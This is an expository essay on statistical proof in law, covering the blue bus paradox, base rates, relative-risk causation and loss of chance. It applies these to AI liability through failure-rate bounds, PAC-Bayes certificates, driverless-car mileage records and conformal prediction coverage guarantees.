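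On Martin Smith's account, evidence gives a verdict "normic support" if the verdict could be wrong only because of something that calls for a special explanation. If one bus in five is red, nobody needs to explain why a red bus was on the road. But if a witness reports a blue bus and it was red, there must be some explanation, such as poor light or a lie. Smith accepts that DNA alone also fails this test, since chance matches sometimes just happen. Marcello Di Bello objects that the test would exclude fingerprints for the same reason. The test would also prevent a developer from relying on a low failure rate alone, because a system known to fail once in 1,000 cases will sometimes fail without anything unusual having happened.

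Sarah Moss's standard of proof uses probabilities but also requires knowledge. She argues that a probabilistic belief, such as "Blue Bus is probably liable", can itself be knowledge. A civil court can find for Mrs. Brown only if it gives liability a probability of at least 0.5 and that probabilistic belief amounts to knowledge. If a market share cannot provide such knowledge, Mrs. Brown loses. An opponent can reply that a market share does provide it, because a fact-finder who has heard only the 80% figure seems to know that the bus was probably blue, much as a card player knows the odds of drawing an ace.

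Ross challenges all these accounts by adding more statistics to the blue bus case. In his version, Blue Bus runs 75% of the buses. Tire marks at the scene match 90% of its buses and 5% of Red Bus's, and a hubcap on the road matches 96% and 2%. If the tires and hubcaps are independent, the odds that the bus was blue are:

(75/25) × (90/5) × (96/2) = 3 × 18 × 48 = 2,592 to 1

It is hard to accept that the victim should still lose, and Ross concludes that the problem cannot be only that the evidence is statistical. A defender of Thomson could reply that the bus itself left the tire marks and the hubcap, so they are traces of this accident and not just facts about two fleets. That reply seems right, so the important question is whether the evidence could have been different if the event had gone differently.

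### The case for accepting the statistics

A few writers would let Mrs. Brown win. Over 100 accidents like hers, a court that always found against Blue Bus would be right about 80 times, compared with about 20 for a court that never did. Eyewitnesses and fingerprint examiners also make mistakes, often at rates that nobody has measured, so preferring them to statistics may be a prejudice. Posner objected that Blue Bus would pay for all 100 accidents and Red Bus for none, so the rule would punish a company for being large.

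The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a more practical reply, from David Kaye and Dale Nance. A plaintiff who offers only a percentage has often failed to produce evidence a court would expect to see, and the fact-finder can lower the probability of liability for that reason. This reply does not solve the gatecrasher case, in which no better evidence exists, but it is strong in disputes about AI systems, which can keep a record of everything they receive and produce.

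### A failure rate as a defense

A failure rate is direct evidence about a system in general, so a regulator can use it to judge whether the system misses too many emergencies. European product law even allows a court to treat every unit in a product group as defective when the group has an abnormally high failure rate. But the rate is only a base rate for deciding whether the system failed on one occasion, where it can serve as the prior probability.

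The triage developer might argue that its system fails in 1 case in 1,000, so it is 99.9% likely that it did not fail here. That would be correct for a patient picked at random from everyone who arrived. But this patient had a heart attack in the waiting room, which is far more common after a failure. Suppose that such an injury follows half of all failures and 1 in 2,000 correct outputs. Then:

odds of failure = (1/999) × (0.5/0.0005) = 1000/999 ≈ 1

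If a patient is injured, the odds that the system failed in that case are about even. Among a million patients, the system would fail for 1,000, and about 500 of them would be injured. It would be correct for the other 999,000, and about 500 of them would be injured too.

The developer has made much the same mistake as the prosecution in the English trial of Sally Clark, whose two baby sons had died. A pediatrician testified that the chance of two natural deaths in such a family was 1 in 73 million, wrongly treating the deaths as independent. Even a correct figure would have meant little until the jury compared it with the chance that a mother would kill two of her children, which is also tiny. An appeal court eventually reversed her conviction. In the triage case, failures are rare, but heart attacks in the waiting room after a correct ranking are rare too.

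The result depends heavily on all three figures. With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the probability that the system failed drops to about 9%. If the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 but the injury follows only 1 in 20,000 correct outputs, the probability rises to about 91%. The test of 3,000 patients puts a limit on the failure rate, but it cannot show how often a failure leads to injury, because no failures occurred in it.

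The patient can also dispute which failure rate applies to him. If he is a diabetic man over 60 and the system fails for 1 in 200 such patients, the odds of failure rise to about five to one, assuming the other two figures stay the same. Everyone belongs to many groups with different rates, and philosophers call the question of which group to use the reference class problem. Shonubi, for example, was both a heroin courier and a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge. One proposal is to use the group defined by every feature that the data show to be relevant. That would exclude toll collecting, but a developer may have tested very few diabetic men over 60.

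### Logs and replay

If the odds of a failure start out even, the log of the patient's visit can change them greatly. A useful log records what the nurse entered, which version of the system was running, and what it returned. Suppose the nurse entered chest pain spreading to the left arm, and that such an entry is 20 times as likely when the system has failed as when it has ranked the patient correctly. The odds of a failure then rise from even to 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%. If she entered only a twisted ankle, the odds would fall. Often the calculation will be unnecessary, because doctors who can see what the system received and returned can judge whether the ranking was wrong. The general failure rate then hardly matters.

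Investigators can also replay the case by running the recorded input through the same version of the system. The developer has to keep that version, because an updated one may behave differently. Investigators may find out what led to the low ranking by changing one entry at a time. Some AI systems choose their outputs partly at random, so a single correct replay does not show that the original output was correct. Repeated replays also give only a rate, but it is specific to the patient's own symptoms. Neither a log nor a replay can recover a symptom that the nurse did not enter.

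Logs pass most of the philosophers' tests because the event itself produced the log, a different output would normally have left a different entry, and a false entry would need an explanation. But developers often control the logs. If a developer relies on its failure rate and does not produce the log, Kaye and Nance's argument applies to the defense, and the fact-finder has a reason to give the rate less weight. US federal courts can let a jury presume that lost electronic records were unfavorable, but only if the party that lost them intended to keep them from the other side.

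### Causation and the doubling of risk

Proof that the system failed leaves open whether the failure caused the injury. On causation, courts have long used statistics about groups, mostly in cases about drugs and toxic substances. The usual measure is relative risk (RR), the rate of an illness among exposed people divided by the rate among similar people who were not exposed. If 30 in 10,000 exposed people fall ill and 10 in 10,000 others do, the relative risk is 3. About 10 of the 30 would have fallen ill anyway, so the exposure accounts for the other 20, or two thirds. The general formula for this share is:

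(RR − 1) / RR

The share exceeds one half only if the relative risk exceeds 2. Many American courts have therefore required a doubling of risk before group studies alone can prove causation by a preponderance of the evidence. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), families blamed the morning-sickness drug Bendectin for birth defects, and a federal appeals court required their experts to show that the drug had more than doubled the risk. The New Jersey Supreme Court was more flexible in *Landrigan v. Celotex* (1992), where the relative risk of colon cancer from asbestos was 1.55 in one study. That gives a share of only about 35%, but the court allowed an expert to combine the study with facts about the individual, such as the absence of other risk factors.

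The formula can also underestimate the harm. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins pointed out that it counts only extra cases. If an exposure makes someone fall ill at 60 instead of 70, it has harmed them without adding to the lifetime count of cases.

Courts have reasons to accept group statistics here even though they reject them in the blue bus case. They have little choice with many diseases, because no doctor can tell from a tumor what caused it. A relative risk also estimates the effect of the defendant's own product, whereas a market share shows only how many buses the defendant runs.

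English judges have been warier. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), a woman had died of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Dust at the factory where she worked had raised her risk by 18% over the risk from the general environment, which on the formula gives a probability of about 15% that the factory dust caused her disease. Her daughter still won in the UK Supreme Court. Because science cannot establish which exposure caused a mesothelioma, English law makes an exception for the disease and holds employers liable if they wrongfully and materially increase the risk. The justices differed over other diseases. Lord Phillips saw no objection in principle to using a doubled risk, if the studies were sound. Lord Rodger thought that a claimant must prove what actually caused the illness, not merely that statistics made one cause probable.

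AI systems will often raise a risk without being the only possible cause of the harm. Suppose that 20 in 10,000 patients with chest pain suffer lasting heart damage when nurses do the triage, and 30 in 10,000 do when the AI system does it. The relative risk is 1.5. None of the 30 could prove causation from these figures alone, even though the system harmed about 10 of them. If 50 suffered damage under the system instead, the relative risk would be 2.5 and all 50 could prove causation, even though about 20 would have suffered the damage anyway. Under a strict doubling rule, a developer could raise a risk by 90% and never pay damages unless patients had other evidence, such as how long each one waited.

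### Market share and loss of chance

Some courts avoid this all-or-nothing result by awarding part of the damages. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women developed cancer because their mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy, but so many companies had sold it that the women could not identify who made the pills their mothers took. The California court allowed a claim against companies that together held a substantial share of the market. Each company had to pay in proportion to its share unless it proved it could not have made those pills. On the same principle, Blue Bus would pay 80% of Mrs. Brown's damages and Red Bus 20%. This answers Posner's objection if both companies drive equally safely.

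Market-share liability fits AI less well. Logs will usually show which system was used, and the triage patient already knows which one ranked him. Competing systems also fail at different rates, unlike pills made to a single formula. The doctrine might help the victim of a fraudster who used one of several voice-cloning services, if such services were liable at all.

A patient may sue over delayed treatment even though prompt treatment would probably not have saved him from injury. Some courts treat the lost chance of a better outcome as an injury in its own right. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the court that had decided *Smith v. Rapid Transit* upheld an award to the family of a man whose doctor had diagnosed his stomach cancer too late. The jury put his chance of survival at the time of the doctor's negligence at 37.5%, and the family received 37.5% of the full damages. The House of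 Lords rejected this approach in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), where a delay had cut a patient's chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. Because he would probably not have been cured even without the delay, he received no damages.

If the delay took away a 40% chance of avoiding the damage, the triage patient might therefore recover 40% of his loss in Massachusetts and nothing in England. He would still have to prove to the ordinary standard that the system had failed. The Massachusetts court also limited its ruling to medical malpractice, so he could use it more easily against the hospital than against the developer.

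## Failure-rate bounds from testing and learning theory

The odds that the triage system failed the man in the waiting room depended heavily on its failure rate. A developer can put an upper limit on that rate either by testing the finished system on fresh cases or by calculating a limit from the system's own training data. Both methods conclude that the failure rate is at most p with confidence 1 − α, where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. Testing nearly always provides better evidence, even though the two results may look identical.

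### Counting failures in a test

A clean test of 3,000 patients gave a bound of about 0.1%. Suppose instead that the system missed 3 emergencies. The measured rate is now 0.1%, so the upper bound has to be higher. Clopper and Pearson published the standard way to calculate it in 1934. If the true rate is p, the chance of k misses or fewer in n independent cases is:

P(at most k misses) = Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), for i = 0 to k

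Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n cases are the misses. The upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of k or fewer misses falls to α. With k = 3, n = 3,000 and α = 0.05, the bound is about 0.26%. A system with that miss rate would miss nearly 8 emergencies in 3,000 on average, and would miss 3 or fewer only 5% of the time.

Statisticians call this bound exact. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, explain that an exact method is correct at least as often as its stated confidence level, whatever the true rate, and recommend such methods for certifying the safety of control systems. Software often reports a two-sided 95% interval instead, which here runs from about 0.02% to 0.29%. That interval splits the 5% chance of error between its two ends, so its upper end is a 97.5%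 bound. Two experts could therefore correctly report different "95%" figures from the same test.

A regulator could turn the bound into a pass mark. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes certifying a system only if its exact upper bound is no higher than a threshold fixed in advance. If the threshold were 0.2%, a triage system tested on 3,000 patients could pass with at most 1 miss. Even a system with a true miss rate of 0.1%, half the permitted rate, would pass only about 20% of the time. With 10,000 patients it would pass about 80% of the time, so the developer of a good system would have an incentive to run a larger test.

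Bounds for particular groups of patients require more testing. deVadoss calculates that a guarantee for a group that makes up 1% of cases needs a random sample of all cases 100 times as large as a sample drawn only from that group. The developer would have to test about 300,000 patients, without a miss in that group, to support a bound of 1 in 1,000 for it.

### Hoeffding's inequality

Many proposals for certifying AI use a simpler formula, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963:

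failure rate ≤ measured rate + √(ln(1/α) / (2n))

For 3 misses in 3,000, Hoeffding's bound is 0.1% plus a margin of 2.2 percentage points, or about 2.3%. The exact bound from the same data was 0.26%. Both are valid, but Hoeffding's is nine times as high because its margin must be wide enough for any failure rate, including rates near 50%, where samples vary most. The margin would be the same if the system had missed no emergencies.

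Hoeffding's inequality works for any score between 0 and 1, such as a rating of how serious each error was, while the exact binomial bound works only for outcomes that either happen or do not. Levy's proposed certificate averages scores of this kind and uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the margin. For a simple count of misses, a court has no reason to prefer Hoeffding's inequality. There are also tighter formulas for scores. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) describes one that would give about 0.31% for the triage test.

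### Bounds from training data

Both methods assume that the developer settled on the system before testing it. The developer cannot simply reuse the training examples as test cases, because training picks a model that does well on them. If there are enough candidate models, some will do well by luck.

Suppose the developer tries 20 versions of the triage system on the same 3,000 patients and keeps the best. To correct for this and keep the total chance of a false bound at or below 5%, it can allow each version only a twentieth of that, or 0.25%. Hoeffding's margin then rises from 2.2 to 3.2 percentage points. If the chosen version missed nothing, its exact bound rises from 0.1% to 0.2%.

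A PAC bound, short for "probably approximately correct", applies the same correction to every model that training could have produced. Call the set of possible models H and their number |H|. If each model gets an equal share of α, Hoeffding's formula becomes:

error rate ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/α)) / (2n))

The logarithm keeps the correction small when there are few candidates. Even a million of them would add only about 14 to the sum inside the brackets. But a modern network has far more possible forms than that. Take one with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and suppose that each takes up 16 bits of memory. The network has 2^16,000,000,000 possible forms, so ln|H| is about 1.1 × 10^10. With a million training examples, the margin is:

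√(1.1 × 10^10 / (2 × 10^6)) ≈ 74

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a limit of 74 gives no information, and researchers call such a bound vacuous. The developer would need about 5.5 billion examples to bring the margin below 1 and about 5.5 × 10^15 to bring it down to 0.1%. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) likewise attributes the failure of classical bounds on large models mainly to the number of parameters in those models. The bound can be this loose even for an excellent network, because the formula accounts for every network that training could conceivably have produced, including ones that no realistic training run would reach.

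### PAC-Bayes and compression

PAC-Bayes bounds divide α unequally among the possible models. Before seeing the training data, the developer distributes weight over the models, and those with more weight get a smaller penalty. This distribution is called a prior, but unlike the prior that the two sides' experts would argue over in the patient's lawsuit, it need not represent anyone's beliefs. If it is badly chosen, the bound is looser but still valid.

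One common choice gives more weight to models with short descriptions. If a file of L bits is enough to reconstruct the model, then L × ln 2 replaces ln|H| in the formula, as *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) sets out. There are few short descriptions, so a model with one is unlikely to fit a million examples by luck. A developer who can compress a model heavily without making it much worse can therefore obtain a useful bound.

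Progress has been slow. Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound for a neural network in 2017. By 2022, the best bound on the error rate of a network that classifies photographs in the standard ImageNet collection was 40.9%, according to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025). The first useful bounds for large language models came in 2024.

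Qiu and colleagues now have the tightest bounds for general language models with a billion parameters. They train a "student" model on text it generates itself, while a "teacher" model selects which samples the student learns from. The file that encodes the student needs to record only the teacher's selections, about 1 bit per parameter, whereas the previous best method stored the parameters themselves at 4 bits each. The bound gets tighter as models grow, if the training data grow in proportion. But it limits only the model's average error in predicting the next fragment of text, which a court is unlikely to ask about. It also covers only the student, an imperfect copy of the model a company would sell.

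Lamb and colleagues' results are closer to a legal question. They studied "judges", language models that decide whether another model's response is safe. The researchers made each judge by adapting an existing model to new examples with very small adjustments. Only the adjustment counts toward the description, because the original model was fixed before the examples came in. For one judge with 8 billion parameters, the smallest adjustment took 80 bits. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies systems that learn from rewards and also counts only the change to an existing model.

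With 300,567 examples, the best judge had a 95% bound of 16.9% on its error rate, which was 16.2% on separate test cases. The bound was tight, but the judge it certified was wrong about one time in six. With only 792 examples, the best bounds for the five judges ranged from 36% to 40%, although their measured error rates were between 14% and 20%. Judges adapted in the ordinary way were more accurate, with error rates of about 14% on the large data set, but their adjustments took at least 800,000 bits and their bounds were vacuous, so a developer who wanted a certificate would have had to choose a less accurate judge.

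### Why a court would prefer the test

A modest number of examples held out of training usually gives a tighter bound than the training data does. Lamb and colleagues compared their certificates with bounds from held-out examples. On the set of 792 examples, the held-out examples gave the tighter bound once they made up about 10% of the total (about 80 examples). On a set of nearly 29,000, about 1% was enough.

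The test also fits the legal dispute better. It measures the failure that matters to the parties, such as a missed emergency, in the product the hospital bought. A training-data bound limits whatever error the researchers defined, and it applies only if the training examples are a random sample of the cases the system will handle. The developer can draw test patients from the hospital's waiting room, but nobody assembles a language model's training text by randomly sampling the cases it will handle.

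An opposing expert can check a test by running the system on new patients. To check a PAC-Bayes certificate, the expert needs the training data, the model's parameters and the program that reconstructs the model from its description. Many developers keep these secret. A jury can also follow a count of 3 misses in 3,000 patients more easily than a bound that depends on the length of a compressed file.

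Lamb and colleagues object that a test bound gives no insight into why a model performs well on new cases. That explanation matters to researchers, but a court deciding whether a system misses too many emergencies does not need it. Their method is more useful when labeled cases are so scarce that the developer needs all of them for training. A developer with a few hundred records of a rare disease might be in that position, although a bound of 36% would not help it much at trial.

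### Harms too rare to test for

The best test bound still requires many trials when the harm is rare. For 99% confidence, the number of trials without a failure is:

| Failure rate to establish | Exact bound | Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 | 2.3 million |
| 1 in a million | 4.6 million | 2.3 trillion |
| 1 in a billion | 4.6 billion | 2.3 × 10^18 |

Under Hoeffding's inequality, showing that a failure rate is ten times lower takes a hundred times as many trials. Levy cites aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours as a model for AI regulation, but a certificate with a Hoeffding margin could never establish a rate close to that.

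Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that no feasible amount of testing could confirm such rates for software on which lives depend. For 99% confidence, one machine would have to run without failure for 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years, and a thousand machines would still need 525 years. Butler and Finelli also considered systems in which separately written programs back each other up. As with a second triage model that checks the first, the backup adds as much reliability as it appears to only if the programs fail independently. Confirming that independence would take as much testing as confirming the failure rate directly, and experiments with less reliable programs had found that their failures were not independent.

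Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking what someone should believe after a clean run. If a person starts with no useful opinion about the failure rate and sees a system run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours is roughly:

t / (t + s)

A year without failure therefore gives about an even chance of another year without failure, and only about a 1% chance of another hundred.

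AI software can be tested faster than an aircraft. Ten thousand copies, each handling one case per second, would get through 4.6 billion cases in under six days. But the developer would still need that many realistic, independent cases and a reliable way to tell whether the system failed in each one.

### What driverless miles have established

Driverless cars are the best example of a system with enough real use to test these calculations. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, calculates that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would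 take 8.8 billion miles.

Commercial fleets have since grown far beyond 100 cars. Waymo, the leading American operator of driverless taxis, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. A Chinese news brief, 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026), reports that Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Waymo's parent company, said in late October that Waymo had driven more than 300 million autonomous miles.

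Passing 275 million miles meets Kalra and Paddock's condition only if there were no deaths. One fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo counts fatal and serious-injury crashes together, regardless of fault. Its figures imply about 3 such crashes, compared with about 58 expected for average human drivers over the same distance in the same cities. The 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is about 0.029 per million miles, roughly a seventh of the human rate of 0.21. This is strong evidence about serious crashes as a whole, much stronger than the same mileage can provide about deaths alone.

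Tesla said in December 2026 that its robotaxis had passed 10 million miles, although Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that it was unclear whether this included supervised driving. Even if the cars had no serious crashes in that distance, the upper bound on their serious-crash rate would be 0.3 per million miles. That is above the human rate in Waymo's cities, so the record would not be enough to show that the cars were safer than human drivers.

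A good average can also hide a specific danger. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones led California regulators to intervene. The human crash rates in Waymo's comparison exclude freeways, so they could not have shown whether its cars were safer there. Waymo uses a separate safety case to decide whether a new version of its software is ready for the road, and uses crash data only as a later check.

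### Ways past the limit

A developer who cannot run billions of trials can combine a smaller test with prior evidence, such as the record of an earlier version or a mathematical proof about part of the software. Suppose that a system's failure rate is either 1 in a billion or 1 in a million, and that the prior evidence makes the lower rate 90% likely. Testing 10,000 cases without a failure raises that probability only to 90.1%, because a system with either rate would almost certainly pass. Testing 3 million cases without a failure raises it to 99.4%. After a test of ordinary size, nearly all the confidence in the lower rate comes from the prior evidence.

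The added assumption is that the prior evidence applies to the present system. Waymo's 271.3 million miles accumulated over several years, and they support a claim about today's software only if it is at least as safe as the versions that drove most of those miles. deVadoss would not allow this inference and treats any change to a certified system as a reason to withdraw the claim. That rule is safe, but a developer who improved its software would have to start counting again from zero. In court, the developer could reasonably offer the earlier record if an expert explained what had changed and why the change was unlikely to make crashes more frequent.

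Another approach is to count minor failures, which are more common, and extrapolate to serious ones. Waymo's data allow a check on this method. In the cities where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 18 crashes with any injury for every crash with a serious one. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, so the human ratio predicts about 10 serious-injury crashes over 271.3 million miles. They had about 3. The extrapolation assumed that Waymo's cars would have the same ratio as human drivers, but theirs was about 60 to 1. The method overestimated serious crashes in this case, but it would underestimate serious failures for a system that makes few small errors and an occasional disastrous one.

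Developers can also measure how close a system comes to failing. In the method Levy describes, testers feed a network many slightly altered copies of an input and, for each copy, record the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. They then fit a normal distribution (a bell curve) to these scores and calculate how often a score would exceed the failure threshold, even if none did in the test. If the threshold is six standard deviations above the average, the estimated failure rate is about 1 in a billion, and the estimate may require only a few hundred samples.

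The one-in-a-billion figure depends on the far end of the curve, where the testers have no data. The logistic distribution has much the same shape as the normal distribution near the middle, but it gives a chance of about 1 in 53,000 of crossing the same line. The method checks whether the scores fit a normal distribution, and Levy acknowledges that some do not. With 100 samples, this check will often fail to tell the two curves apart. The patient's expert could therefore accept every test result and still challenge the figure by showing that another plausible curve fits the same scores.

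## Conformal prediction and its coverage guarantee

Suppose the developer rebuilds the triage system so that it returns a list of possible diagnoses for each patient. Conformal prediction is a method for deciding how long each list must be so that, for example, at least 90% of lists contain the true diagnosis. Statisticians call this share the coverage. Unlike a failure-rate test, which measures a finished system, conformal prediction adjusts the system's output to reach a target the developer chooses.

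### How split conformal prediction works

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains step by step. The developer trains the model as usual but holds back a calibration set, here 1,000 patients whose diagnoses doctors have confirmed. For each patient, the model assigns a probability to every possible diagnosis. The developer then scores how badly the prediction fits by subtracting the probability of the true diagnosis from one. If a patient had appendicitis and the model gave it a probability of 0.8, the score is 0.2.

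Next, the developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and picks a cut-off. With n calibration patients and a permitted error rate of a, the cut-off is the score in position (n + 1) × (1 − a), rounded up. For 1,000 patients and a 90% target (a = 0.1), that is the 901st score.

Suppose the 901st score is 0.93. The list for a new patient then includes every diagnosis that the model gives a probability of at least 0.07. A patient with chest pain might get a list of three diagnoses: muscle strain (0.45), acid reflux (0.30) and heart attack (0.15), while a patient with an obviously sprained ankle might get only one.

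The method assumes only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration patients and the new patient is equally probable. Random draws from the same population satisfy this assumption, but a change in the population served can break it. If exchangeability holds, the new patient's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 positions in the combined ranking. The list contains the true diagnosis if the score falls within the first 901 positions, which has a probability of 901/1,001, or just over 90%.

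The coverage guarantee holds even if the model is poor. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores were random noise, the lists would be random selections of diagnoses, just long enough to reach the target coverage. A court that hears about 90% coverage should also ask how long the lists are, because a list of every known disease has perfect coverage but does not help a nurse.

### Calibrating only once

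The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. Any one set gives a cut-off that is somewhat too strict or too lenient. With 1,000 calibration patients, the actual coverage has a standard deviation of about one percentage point, and Angelopoulos and Bates put the typical range at 88% to 92%.

Small calibration sets are much less reliable. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, tested the method on microscope images of colon tissue. With only 10 calibration images and a 90% target, 19% of calibrations gave coverage below 85%, close to the theoretical prediction of about 20% (0.85^10). The shortfall disappeared with 200 images. Kladny and colleagues object that researchers often advertise the guarantee as valid for calibration sets of any size. That claim is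 true only on average over repeated calibrations with fresh data, whereas a hospital will usually calibrate once and then use the system on thousands of patients.

Defenders of the method can answer that a developer who calibrates once should set a higher coverage target. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (Bian and Barber, 2023) describes a guarantee for a single calibration, obtained by adding a margin from Hoeffding's inequality to the target. With 1,000 patients, a developer who aims for 93.9% coverage can be 95% confident of getting at least 90%. An exact binomial calculation lowers the required target to about 92%. With 10 patients, no cut-off gives that confidence, because even setting it at the highest score leaves a 35% chance (0.9^10) that coverage is below 90%. Getting that chance below 5% takes at least 29 patients.

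Kladny and colleagues know of this stronger guarantee but consider it useful only for very large calibration sets. That seems too pessimistic for common complaints, since a hospital can find 1,000 confirmed cases, and with that many the stricter target lengthens the lists only slightly. Their criticism is much stronger for rare diseases with a few dozen confirmed cases.

Other researchers have tried to get more out of small data sets. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guarantee for a single calibrated model that remains informative when data are scarce, as they are for some aircraft parts. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu, 2026) instead uses full conformal prediction, which refits the model for each candidate answer so that the same data can be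 used for training and calibration. It reports steadier coverage than with the split method. But Bian and Barber proved that, without further assumptions, full conformal prediction with a 90% target can have almost no coverage on nearly a tenth of data sets and almost perfect coverage on the rest. An expert witness can state a confidence level for the split method's coverage without those assumptions.

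### Averages over patients

The guarantee also averages over patients. Coverage of 90% overall is compatible with 50% for a tenth of patients and 94.4% for everyone else:

0.1 × 0.50 + 0.9 × 0.944 ≈ 0.90

The patients with low coverage are often the difficult cases. Cotton (2026), in *Marginally Useful*, accepts that the guarantee holds but shows that a common version of conformal prediction for numerical outcomes gives every prediction the same margin of error. That margin is wider than necessary for easy cases and too narrow for hard ones, and more data does not correct this.

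*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such gaps in forecasts of Alzheimer's disease. It checked the highest-risk group for each of several attributes, such as age, genes and severity of dementia. With standard methods, coverage for that group fell below the target in 57 of 68 combinations of group, model and target, although overall coverage was correct. In one cohort with a 90% target, the forecast ranges covered 91% of visits by men but only 83% of visits by patients with more severe dementia.

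Separate calibration for each group, the obvious remedy, can lower coverage when a group is small. For patients with two copies of a high-risk gene variant, it reduced coverage from 87% to 56%. The researchers raised coverage to 91% by pooling calibration data and keeping each group's range at least as wide as the general one, but this widened the ranges. Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, found a similar trade-off in hospital records, where methods that improved coverage for vulnerable groups often returned much longer lists.

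In the triage case, the group that matters most is patients having a heart attack. If they make up 1% of arrivals, a system that never listed heart attack could still reach 90% coverage, because missing all of them would use only one of the ten percentage points of permitted error. The developer can prevent this by calibrating on heart attack patients alone. To put heart attack on the list for 99% of them, the developer would need at least 99 such patients in the calibration set.

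### Why no method can promise coverage to each individual

Ideally, every patient would have a 90% chance of a correct list given his own age, pulse, symptoms and history. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains why no method can usefully guarantee this without further assumptions. A patient's exact combination of measurements will probably never have occurred before, so other patients' diagnoses are informative about his only if we assume that similar patients tend to have similar illnesses. Without that assumption, a method could guarantee coverage for him only by listing almost every possible diagnosis. For numerical predictions, the ranges would have to be infinitely long on average.

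Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker promise of 90% coverage in every group that contains at least a tenth of patients. A developer can keep this promise by raising overall coverage to 99%, because even if all the wrong lists went to one group with a tenth of the patients, only 10% of that group would get one. But the lists would be very long, and the researchers proved that no method can do substantially better if the promise has to hold for every possible group.

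A developer therefore has to choose groups before calibration or make assumptions about which patients are alike. Much the same choice arises in the reference class problem, but the parties to a lawsuit argue about the right group after the injury, when the developer can no longer calibrate for it.

### Coverage as a safety certificate

Some engineers have used the single-calibration guarantee to certify that a control system is safe. Coppola and Mazo show that this is invalid because the guarantee concerns how often a prediction is right, not how often the system fails.

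The triage test can illustrate the argument. Suppose the developer scores each of the 3,000 test patients 1 if the system missed an emergency and 0 if it did not. The developer sets up the conformal procedure to predict "no miss" for future patients if the test finds no misses, and "either a miss or no miss" otherwise. The procedure then guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the prediction will be right for at least 99.9% of future patients.

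Suppose the system misses an emergency in 1 patient in 500, twice the rate that the 99.9% seems to rule out. It will almost certainly miss at least one emergency during the test, so the procedure will predict "either a miss or no miss". That prediction is always right because it covers every outcome, so the guarantee holds even for this dangerous system. If the system misses no emergencies during the test, the developer can claim a miss rate below 0.1%, but that bound comes from the exact binomial method that Coppola and Mazo recommend.

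They also criticize engineers who set the permitted error rate after seeing the test results. In *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) agree that the rate must be fixed in advance. They propose correcting for every number of failures the test might have produced, but this loosens the bound. In their simulations with 1,500 test cases, the corrected bound averaged 2.80%, compared with 2.26% for the binomial bound.

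Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, use conformal prediction to decide when a controller should switch to a backup policy, and again to certify the combined system. A lawyer who receives such a certificate should ask when the engineers chose the error rate, and whether the guarantee applies to the system's failures or only to a prediction about them.

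### Controlling the cost of errors

Ordinary coverage treats all omissions alike, although leaving a heart attack off the list is much worse than leaving off a sprain. Conformal risk control replaces coverage with a loss, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how bad each error is. The developer might assign a loss of 1 to an omitted heart attack and 0.1 to an omitted minor illness. It then lengthens the lists until the calibration data satisfy:

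(total loss + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ chosen limit

With 1,000 patients and a limit of 0.02, the total loss can be at most about 19. The expected loss for the next patient is then no more than 0.02, if exchangeability holds and longer lists never increase the loss. Somebody still has to make a value judgment about how many sprains are as bad as one heart attack.

This guarantee, too, is an average over calibration sets. Two related methods, learn-then-test and risk-controlling prediction sets, instead limit, with a stated confidence, the average loss of the particular system that was calibrated. Kladny and colleagues say that their criticism does not generally apply to these methods. If the loss counts only missed emergencies, the methods limit the rate of missed emergencies, which is the kind of failure-rate bound a regulator needs.

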